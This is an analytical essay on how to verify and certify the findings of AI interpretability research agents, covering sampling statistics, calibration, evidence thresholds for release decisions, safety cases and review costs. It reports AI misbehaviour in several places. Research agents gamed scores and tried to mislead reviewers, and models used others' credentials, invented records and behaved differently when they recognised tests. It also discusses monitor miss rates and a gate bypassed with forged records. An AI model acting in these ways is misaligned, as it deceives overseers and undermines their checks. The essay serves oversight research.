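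An agent could easily repeat the A-Lab's mistake by finding a feature with one SAE and confirming it using only that SAE's activations, since both steps would rely on the same assumptions. Training a second SAE with different settings, or intervening on the model without an SAE, would be a better test. A claim that the feature is new also needs a separate check by someone who knows which features have already been described.

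Independent replication will be harder to arrange than any of this. Geneticists could retest a result with volunteers and laboratories in another country. Few groups have the skills to replicate interpretability findings, and for most frontier models only the developer has the weights. Another team at the same company can repeat the experiment, but it will probably use the same tools and may have the same reasons to want a particular answer. Outsiders can replicate findings about open models such as Gemma and Qwen. A developer that wants outside replication for its own models would have to let outsiders run interventions on them.

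## Checking every finding or certifying the agent

Few groups can replicate interpretability findings, so no one will ever replicate most of what agents report. A team can verify each finding before anyone relies on it, which creates a backlog. Alternatively, the team can certify the agent by measuring how often it is wrong, on a sample of its findings or on a testbed, and then accept its later findings within a stated scope.

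Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader could judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims or by looking at its authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence partly because few people could invent one. Similarly, an ablation report is good evidence only if the agent doesn't make up measurements, so a team that verifies every finding still relies partly on what it knows about the agent.

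### Sixty clean checks

Suppose a team draws 60 of an agent's findings at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.049. So the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. More generally, $n$ clean checks give an upper bound of roughly $3/n$.

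| Clean checks | Upper bound on error rate | Wrong findings allowed per 1,000 | Chance that an agent with 1% errors passes | Chance that an agent with 0.1% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 | 74% | 97% |
| 60 | 5% | 50 | 55% | 94% |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 5% | 74% |

The last two columns show the drawback of requiring a perfect sample. An agent that is wrong once in 100 findings easily meets a 5% limit, but it fails the 60-check test almost half the time. The team could allow one error, but then 60 checks would only show that the error rate is below about 8%. The team also can't keep retesting a failed agent until a sample has no errors, because a bad agent will eventually pass by luck, just as a worthless hypothesis will.

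Current agents seem far from meeting these bounds on harder claims. HyVE's component descriptions scored at most 0.59 on Khan and colleagues' testbed, so a similar agent would probably fail within the first few checks.

### Errors that the checks miss

The $3/n$ bound assumes that checks catch every wrong finding they examine. If they catch only a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes roughly $3/(ns)$. In several tests in the planted-error studies, reviewers caught at best about 70% of errors. With such a reviewer, 60 checks that found no errors would bound the error rate at about 7% instead of 5%.

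That correction works only if the reviewer's misses are spread evenly. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts language-model judges with a check for matrix multiplication that has a proven error rate. To test whether $AB=C$ for matrices of zeros and ones (with arithmetic modulo 2), a program picks a random vector $v$ and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. Whatever the mistake is, a wrong product passes two independent tests at most a quarter of the time, and more tests lower that limit. A judge model, however, may confidently prefer the wrong answer on one kind of case. If it accepts every feature label that confuses Portuguese with accented letters, running it again won't catch them, and its finding no errors in a sample is no evidence that this mistake is absent.

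Even a good check can miss errors if they are confined to a rare kind of claim. Suppose 3% of an agent's findings claim that some component doesn't matter, and all of those claims are wrong because the agent ignores backup components. A random sample of 60 findings would include none of them 16% of the time, and the agent would then pass if its other work were perfect. The team should therefore sample each kind of claim separately, which multiplies the number of checks.

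Even this may not be enough for rarer errors. If one finding in 1,000 contains a particular error, a certification sample of 300 and a later recheck of 50 have about a 70% chance of both missing it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that sampling can prove a claim wrong but can't certify it, because a counterexample may lie between the samples. One of its examples is a security gate for agents that blocked every unauthorised action in its tests. The tests hadn't covered forged confirmation records, and when 10% of the records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The statistical bound still holds, but it only limits how often errors occur in findings like the sampled ones. A team that can't tolerate even one error of some kind needs a different guarantee.

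### What voids a certificate

The scope of a certificate needs to name the agent's model version, prompt and tools, the model it studies and the kind of claim it makes. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that gives each pair of agent and task one reliability level. The agent answers each question several times, for example ten, and a person confirms or rejects its most frequent answer on a small batch of questions. The guarantee holds even if the agent has systematic biases, because a weaker agent gets a lower level, but it applies only to new questions that resemble those in the batch.

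Small changes to an agent can affect its performance, so a new prompt should void the agent's certificate even if it seems to mean the same as the old one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and simulated customer service (τ-bench). They ran each task five times and reworded the instructions in five ways. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was phrased differently.

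A better model isn't a good reason to extend an agent's certificate. Across 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much more than reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. They also recommend repeating the tests over time, because the software and data around an agent can change even when the agent doesn't. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date.

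Certificates transfer poorly to a new target model or a harder kind of claim. Gemini did about as well as Claude at describing components on the testbed but far worse on Llama. All the models Khan and colleagues tested also scored higher on tags than on descriptions, so a certificate for tags would have been misleading about descriptions.

Carlsmith suggests studying how performance carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. If people can judge physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. An interpretability team could measure how an agent's error rate rises from feature labels to component roles, and use this to predict the rate for circuits. The prediction gets weaker as the claims get harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't directly measure how well an agent generalises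 to a task if they can't judge its performance on that task.

The method also fails if the agent behaves differently when it expects a check. An agent could easily recognise the small algorithmic models of a testbed and work more carefully on them. The team can guard against this better by drawing the sample from ordinary findings after the agent has submitted them, because the agent can't know which ones the team will choose. The agent could still recognise kinds of findings the team can't check.

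### Letting confidence direct the checks

A team can spend its checks on the doubtful findings if the agent gives right findings higher confidence ratings than wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and AUROC measures it. Calibration alone is not enough. An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the findings it rates at 80% are right, and likewise for other ratings. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every finding 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the team decide what to check.

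Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are wrong and the team can check 200. A random selection would include about 20 of the wrong ones. The 200 lowest-rated findings would include about 28 if the ratings have an AUROC of 0.58, and about 76 if the AUROC is 0.9. Both estimates assume that the ratings of correct and wrong findings follow bell curves with equal spread.

The value of 0.58 comes from coding, not interpretability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Each solution was then inspected by a separate agent, running on the same model that wrote it, which estimated the solution's chance of being right.

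| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A rule that accepted every solution rated 70% or higher would have accepted 72% of the failed ones. Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced this to 45%. On one task, the ordinary reviewer rated a plausible one-line fix at 85%, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field and rated it at 25%. For GPT, however, the new instruction lowered ratings of good and bad solutions about equally. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration by rescaling GPT's original ratings, which takes almost no effort but doesn't change which findings look doubtful.

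These models are no longer the newest. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that recent models were clearly better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable models often had neither better calibration nor better discrimination.

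Training can improve an agent's calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent in a simulated household for confidence that matched whether it eventually succeeded. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If interpretability agents are similar, their confidence might reflect that circuits are harder than feature labels, which the team already knows, without helping the team tell which of two circuit claims is wrong.

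A separate model can rate the findings instead, but *E-valuator* (2025) notes that a cutoff on these ratings doesn't guarantee how often the resulting decisions will be wrong. Sending only uncertain cases to people also misses confident mistakes. A team that uses confidence to direct its checks should therefore randomly check some of the findings the agent is most sure of. These checks would also show whether the agent has learned that high ratings let it avoid scrutiny.

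### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gives some idea of what routine monitoring of research agents finds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

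Much of the checking happened before there were any results. The agent wrote a short paper describing its method, which the system then froze. One model reviewer read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the paper with the code and rejected methods for material differences or missing details. Any edit to approved code required a new review, and the evaluator scored only approved methods.

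The agents also never learned that each behaviour had a withheld benchmark, and the operating system blocked their access to the benchmark data. The highest-ranked method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the withheld scores to choose among the leading methods, so the scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. They therefore ran a separate behavioural audit, which they did not use to choose methods.

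After each run, a model read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and scored each segment for suspicion from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged transcripts in full, after which 39 of 1,601 (2.4%) were counted as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, with some overlap between the groups. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that got a lucky score, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

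The 2.4% is useful as a count of what this monitor could find. It shows that the agents sometimes tried to get around the rules, and which ones. The sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 3.3%. The monitor's miss rate matters much more, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. If the monitor caught 70% of the cheating, the true rate would be about 3.5%; if it caught 30%, about 8%. The agents and reviewers were all Claude models, so they may share blind spots. Planting known cheating in some of the transcripts would have given an estimate of the miss rate.

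The rate also doesn't measure how often the research was wrong. An agent that unintentionally misread an ablation would count as clean. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, so the rate doesn't apply to agents that do. In a larger version of the experiment, they rejected trained models that showed more signs of recognising a test, because such a model might behave well only during audits. This safeguard didn't cover the agents doing the research.

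An interpretability team could copy the frozen plans, the code review and the isolated test data almost unchanged, but the benchmarks are harder to copy. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that people already knew how to measure, so a score could reveal a bad method even if every reviewer had approved it. A feature label can be tested in a similar way, but a broad claim about a model's mechanisms usually can't.

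### Combining the two policies

Most teams will probably need both approaches, and the best way to choose between them is by how people will use a finding. If a conclusion requires ten independent labels to be right, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. A certificate that is good enough for browsing a feature dictionary can therefore be too weak for research that relies on many of its labels at once.

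Suppose an agent submits 1,000 findings, 50 of them wrong, and later work will build on 100 of the 1,000. Wrong findings are equally common among those 100 and the other 900, and a check catches 80% of the wrong findings it is applied to. The mixed policy is to check all 100 findings that later work will build on and a random 5% of the other 900. Both policies that use a certificate also require a certification sample beforehand.

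| Policy | Checks on this batch | Wrong findings left | Left among the 100 that others build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify everything | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Certify only | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Mixed | 145 | 44 | 1 |

The mixed policy barely reduces the total number of errors, but it protects the most important findings as well as full verification does, with about a seventh of the checks. It works only if the team knows which findings those are. A label that seems routine may later become the basis of a monitor, so the team should mark routine labels as unverified and check each one when someone first builds on it.

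*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides the work by difficulty instead. The team sets a maximum error rate and a confidence level, and the method finds the largest share of agent runs that a judge model can decide alone within those limits. People decide the rest. This would suit routine labels, where the team could measure the judge's errors against careful human checks, but not the findings others build on, because an error there can do far more harm than the average error rate implies.

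The random rechecks show whether the certificate still holds. A team might withdraw it after three failures in a window of 60 rechecks. With perfect checks, an agent with a 1% error rate would lose its certificate in about 2% of windows, an agent with a 5% error rate in 58%, and one with a 10% error rate in 95%. But at a recheck rate of 5%, each window takes 1,200 routine findings to fill, so a team that withdraws a certificate has to reopen the findings it accepted since the last window the agent passed, as well as check new ones.

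Some failures should count as more than one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare, severe failures. By the same reasoning, a single invented measurement should withdraw an interpretability agent's certificate, while a slightly broad feature label can count towards the three. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that requirements should rise with autonomy, since an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. Nobody reviews a certified agent's routine findings except those included in the rechecks.

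## Stricter evidence for safety decisions

An agent whose findings are wrong 5% of the time may be accurate enough to label a feature dictionary, but not to supply findings used to clear a model for release. A finding should have stronger evidence when acting on it would do more harm if it were false, or when the action is harder to undo. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this principle evidence-proportionality.

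### When a finding is good enough to act on

Let $p$ be the chance that a finding is wrong, $B$ the gain from acting on it if it is right, and $C$ the cost of acting on it if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

$$(1-p)B > pC, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p<\frac{B}{B+C}$$

Suppose researchers use an online feature browser to look for things worth studying. A correct label saves them 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. The limit on $p$ is then 10/40, or 25%, so even labels that are wrong 20% of the time are worth showing.

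Now suppose an agent reports that a new model has no mechanism for sabotaging its developer's monitoring, and the company wants to release the model based on that report. Releasing now instead of after more checks is worth $100 million, but if the report is wrong, the model will do $100 billion of damage. The highest acceptable chance that the report is wrong falls to about 0.1%. If other safeguards would prevent 90% of the damage, that limit rises to about 1%.

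$C$ depends partly on how hard an action is to undo, because damage continues until someone notices the mistake and reverses the action. Anyone who spots a wrong label can correct it in a minute. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall weights it has published.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a catastrophe. Aviation regulators can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours because they have accident records and well-defined kinds of failure. Navaie points out that alignment researchers have neither, and so doesn't propose a number. The rule is more useful for comparing uses than for setting an exact limit.

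The limit also depends on what people do with the finding. It generally takes much less evidence to justify pausing a release than going ahead with it. If the agent reports that the model does have a sabotage mechanism, the company might delay the release for a week to investigate. Suppose the delay costs $10 million and acting on a true warning would prevent $10 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile even if the warning has a 99% chance of being wrong. A company that got such warnings every week would need a better way to sort them.

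### Four uses and the evidence each needs

The table below combines the kinds of evidence that researchers have proposed. No developer, journal or regulator has adopted it as a standard.

| Use | If the finding is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Someone wastes an afternoon | A full log and a note that the finding is unverified |
| Publication | Later work builds on the mistake | All of the above, plus a successful rerun, correct predictions on new inputs with close negatives, held-out interventions for any causal claim, and review by a different model that can run code |
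| Monitoring | Harmful behaviour goes unnoticed | All of the above, plus an independent replication and a comparison with the best simple detector, on inputs from the situations that worry the team |
| Release decision | The damage may be permanent | All of the above, plus a replication by outsiders who try to break the finding, tests on planted mechanisms of the same kind, and behavioural evidence that supports the same conclusion |

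At every level, a team needs completeness scores only when it claims that an explanation covers the whole behaviour. A monitor, for example, can catch lies without a full account of how the model lies.

Monitoring needs more evidence than publication because a monitor has to work on inputs that nobody chose. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can help evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that makes a model translate "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron detects doctors or men. A team that monitors for gender bias needs to know which, because only a neuron that detects doctors would imply bias. The team therefore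 has to test the neuron on female doctors and male nurses.

Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which a "refusal" feature found in chat data didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A monitor built on that feature might have worked well in a chatbot but failed in an agent that browses the web.

Navaie proposes four tiers of requirements. Exploratory work must label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Research claims also need an analysis plan, full reporting of null results and a replication package. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent replication or adversarial testing, and a claim that justifies deployment must meet all eight principles of his code. Monitoring has no tier of its own, which is a drawback for interpretability because a monitor continues to rely on a finding after the model and its inputs have changed.

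### Graded evidence outside interpretability

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar approach in draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support drug applications. Under the draft, the risk of relying on a model depends on how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence a company should provide that the model is credible for that use.

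The first factor would be useful for interpretability too. A finding can rest on weaker evidence when it is one of several independent reasons to release a model than when it is the only reason. In the release example, other safeguards raised the tolerable chance of error tenfold.

AI developers also have graded schemes, but these mostly grade the protection a model needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could create new ones. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. One criterion for tracking a capability is that its harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. The framework therefore accounts for severity and reversibility, but a company following it must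 still decide how much evidence a claim about a circuit needs.

### What system cards rely on

OpenAI's evidence about alignment comes mainly from behaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* describes three methods: fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and auditor agents that look for ways to make a model misbehave. None of them involves reading activations. The tests it describes from the GPT-6.2 system cards include checks on whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users or expose sensitive data.

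Agents already produce behavioral evidence for safety decisions. Auditor agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases. A reviewer can confirm such a finding fairly easily by reading the transcript and repeating the task, whereas confirming an interpretability agent's claim about a circuit requires new experiments.

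Anthropic gave interpretability a larger role in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card of September 2025. Its researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. The model's behaviour confirmed the interpretability finding, which made people more cautious about the behavioural results. Using interpretability this way is safer than using it to make the causal claims in system cards that Karvonen and colleagues consider only suggestive.

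Findings about a model's internals could help with some weaknesses of behavioural tests. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how a test will judge them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite, since a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were informative, but their scores could not be taken at face value. Knowing what a model believed about the test would help to interpret its score.

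### What safety cases ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic took this definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) for a set of hypothetical examples in 2024. One example relied on SAEs or similar tools to detect worrying patterns of thought in a model that might sabotage its own evaluation. Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible, and hoped instead for a bound on the probability of catastrophe. To get such a bound from the SAE example, a developer would need to know how often the tools miss a dangerous thought, which current testbeds can't measure for a frontier model.

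Safety assurance specialists have criticised how alignment researchers build these arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses methods from other safety-critical fields to rework existing sketches into a case about deceptive alignment and dangerous weapons capabilities.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier training that treat safety cases as "an aspirational north star". According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards, and not the model's later use. OpenAI acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

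The guidelines call for reviews of the training data, worst-case stress tests, checks on whether models recognise tests, tamper-proof transcripts, written dissents and approval by senior leaders. Neither The Indian Express nor the longer summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on the blog thezvi, mentions evidence from a model's internals. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

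*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. During training, when the company is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI also assesses how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's actions and written reasoning.

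Outside assessors may now provide evidence about model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026 for assessments to complement its safety cases. One of them is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This work is closer to the monitoring level of the ladder than to a release decision. Assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and training data if their evaluation needs them, which is most of what a serious replication requires. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but objected that they gave less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

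### Hostile replication or weak evidence used openly

Navaie wants at least one hostile replication of every major safety claim, done by people who assume the claim is false and try to disprove it. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or red-team study of its main claim.

Because one reader checked only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 28%. The measure also puts new work at a disadvantage, since a paper can't cite a replication done after its publication. The result is still plausible because so few groups can replicate interpretability findings. Navaie suggests that developers make replication possible for private models by sharing sensitive materials with vetted outsiders instead of the public.

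Requiring hostile replication for every finding would keep many out of decisions they could improve. One argument against this requirement is that weak evidence is better than none if people are open about its limits and use it alongside other evidence. OpenAI takes roughly this position on alignment measurement, arguing that its three methods are stronger together than any one alone. Barez and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and doubt that current mechanistic methods are enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

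Simple arithmetic partly supports this view. Suppose that after behavioural tests, there is still a 2% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage. An interpretability agent then runs a search that has a 30% chance of finding such a tendency if it exists, and finds nothing. The chance that the model has the tendency falls to about 1.4%, a small but real improvement.

The company may then relax another safeguard and end up less safe. Suppose the clean search leads it to drop a monitoring system that would have prevented half of the damage. Before the search, the expected damage was 2% × 0.5, or 1% of the full amount. After the search, without monitoring, it is 1.4%, even though the evidence was accurate. Several weak findings can also mislead if they share an assumption, as Bowkis and colleagues argue about automated research in general.

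The two sides are closer than they appear. Navaie's code is meant to let outsiders check and contest the claims that decisions depend on. It places few requirements on exploratory work and doesn't certify that a system is safe. Under either view, weak findings can reasonably justify more caution or guide further tests. A hostile replication is most clearly worth the effort when the decision to release a model or remove a safeguard would depend on the finding.

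### Why finding nothing proves less

Release decisions depend heavily on claims that something is absent. To show that a mechanism exists, an agent has to identify it, and others can then retest the same components. A report that no dangerous mechanism was found gives them nothing specific to retest. As with the AuditBench audits, how reassuring the report is depends on how likely the search was to find such a mechanism if one existed.

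Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a sabotage mechanism, and the company wants a search that finds nothing to lower this to 0.1%, the limit in the release example. Even if the search never raises a false alarm, it would have to detect at least 99.1% of such mechanisms. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a team would have to plant mechanisms in about 330 models and find every one. AuditBench has only 56 models, and even its best tool fell far short of 99%. The planted mechanisms would also have to be as hard to find as natural ones, which is difficult to establish because nobody has a sample of natural ones.

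A search can also miss kinds of failure that its designers didn't think of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Those tests were of behaviour, but an agent that searches for known kinds of deception circuit could easily miss unknown kinds in the same way.

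A model might also hide its intentions during tests. Navaie warns that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", but a pass is evidence of deception only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. If honest models pass 95% of the time and deceptive ones 90%, a pass reduces a 10% chance of deception to about 9.5%, which would hardly justify a release.

Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, is addressing part of this problem in its assessment at OpenAI. Apollo will examine three claims of absence: that training didn't encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. It will also examine whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If it wouldn't be, a clean record of internal use is much less reassuring, because the monitors might have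 missed attempts.

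## How much checking the speedup can bear

Each test makes an accepted finding more expensive, and most teams use interpretability agents to save time. Whether an agent still saves any depends on how many human hours go into each finding that the team accepts:

$$\text{hours per accepted finding}=\frac{s+c}{p}$$

Here $s$ is the time people spend supervising the agent for each candidate finding, for example writing its prompt and fixing its tools. The time they spend checking each candidate is $c$, and $p$ is the share of candidates that survive the checks. Dividing $s + c$ by $p$ gives the time people spend per accepted finding, including the time spent on rejected candidates. If people working without the agent need $h$ hours per accepted finding, the speedup is $h$ divided by that time.

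### A finding that takes 40 hours by hand

Suppose a person takes 40 hours to produce a finding. For each AI candidate, supervision takes 0.5 hours and checking takes 2.2, and one candidate in four survives. Bai and colleagues measured the 2.2 hours as an average for human reviewers; the other figures are invented. Each accepted finding then takes 2.7/0.25 = 10.8 hours, a speedup of 3.7. The table varies the checking time and the survival rate.

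| Checking per candidate | Share that survive | Hours per accepted finding | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 1 in 4 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| 1.1 hours | 1 in 4 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 2.2 hours | 1 in 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 2.2 hours | 1 in 10 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 10 hours | 1 in 4 | 42 | 0.95 |
| 10 hours | 1 in 2 | 21 | 1.9 |

Checks that take 10 hours each eliminate the gain, because the agent saves time only if $c$ is less than $ph-s$, which is 9.5 hours here. Doubling the survival rate helps slightly more than halving the checking time, because it also spreads the supervision over more accepted findings. With 2.2-hour checks, the agent stops saving time once fewer than about 7% of its candidates survive.

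The 40 hours should include all the time people need to produce one accepted finding themselves, including dead ends and review. Suppose the figure covered only the research, and each human finding took another 3.35 hours to check, with 80% passing. Each accepted human finding would then take 43.35/0.8, or about 54 hours, and the speedup would be 5.0. A team that checks only the agent's findings will therefore underestimate the speedup.

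Dividing by $p$ also assumes that when a candidate fails, another can replace it. That is reasonable if a team wants any interesting features from a large dictionary, but not if it needs the answer to one particular question. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses a stricter calculation, in which a person does the whole task by hand whenever the model's version isn't good enough. In the 40-hour example, this gives 0.5 + 2.2 + 0.75 × 40 = 32.7 hours, a speedup of only 1.2.

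A speedup can look much larger when it leaves out review and rework. OpenAI announced that frontier models could do GDPval's tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that the benchmark's own speedup figure for GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 once experts review the output and redo what fails.

### What 2.2 hours of review buys

Bai and colleagues' reviewers completed MechEvalAgent's checklists by hand, which included rerunning each project. This took an average of 1.0 hour for an agent's replication of published work, 2.3 hours for an agent's open-ended project, and 3.35 hours for a human-written repository, which was often longer. The overall average of 2.2 hours therefore includes time spent checking human-written work. The average for agent projects alone is about 1.65 hours, which would raise the speedup in the example to 4.7.

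MechEvalAgent usually finished in under 30 minutes for agent-generated work and in about an hour for human repositories, but a person only has to spend time reading the result. If reading it took 15 minutes and replaced the human check entirely, an accepted finding would take 3 hours of human time, a speedup of 13. But MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the 87 issues that people found, so some accepted findings would have problems that a person would have caught.

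The survival rate also depends on how strictly a team applies the checklist. Since over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, rejecting a finding for any failure would leave fewer than one in ten, and each accepted finding would take more than 27 hours. A team should decide in advance which failures justify rejecting a finding and which, like repeated code, only need a correction.

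Even the human review was fairly light. It didn't include causal interventions withheld from the agent or a replication that started from the question alone. Adding both could easily bring the total closer to the 10 hours at which the example agent stops saving time.

### Reviewers under pressure

The best long-term evidence on review as a bottleneck comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review, rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

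The company kept up partly by doing more human review, but mostly by moving review to automated tools. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from the first human review to the merge (when a change joins the codebase).

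The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which may suggest that much of the earlier review was unnecessary. He et al. are more cautious, because reversals miss many defects and maintenance problems. Reversals would be an even weaker signal in interpretability, because a wrong feature label can go unnoticed in a dictionary for years, whereas broken software often fails a test or annoys a user.

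The pattern may not hold everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. AI-written pull requests typically got human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the bigger problem was that the results did not survive checking. Agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors graded the two results and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, but they drew broad conclusions from small, convenient datasets and gave up on promising ideas too early.

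Grading took the experts days, which is why the study covered only two papers. But people take much longer than 40 hours to produce a whole paper. If a paper takes 500 hours to produce by hand and 16 hours to review, an agent would save time as long as more than about 3% of its papers passed review. Two rejections are too few to tell whether the true rate is above or below that.

Neither He and colleagues' study nor the two-paper study measured how long it takes to review interpretability findings, so their numbers don't belong in the formula. But both studies show that producing work faster doesn't give a team more capacity to review it.

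### Cheap tests first

The table ranks the main tests roughly by how much human time they take. Only the checklist review times are measured, and the others are estimates that would vary a lot between findings.

| Test | Human time per finding | Compute per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the record | Minutes | About the same as the original experiment |
| Predictions on new inputs | Minutes, once the test exists | Low |
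| Review by a model that can run code | Minutes to an hour, to read its objections | Usually under 30 minutes of running time for MechEvalAgent |
| Completeness scores | About an hour, to fix the protocol | Many ablation runs |
| Held-out interventions | A few hours, to write prompts and controls | Low to moderate |
| Checklist review by a person | 1.0 to 2.3 hours for agent work | At least one rerun |
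| Usefulness in a practical task | Days | Often hundreds of attempts |
| Replication by other people | Days to weeks | Similar to the original project |

The table leaves out tests on models with known mechanisms because a team runs those tests once per agent. Sampling also reduces human time, since people check only some of the findings.

For small claims, compute costs very little compared with human time. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, including repeatedly scoring its own explanations. At that rate, 1,000 features would cost at most $1,700, whereas a person spending six minutes on each label would need 100 hours.

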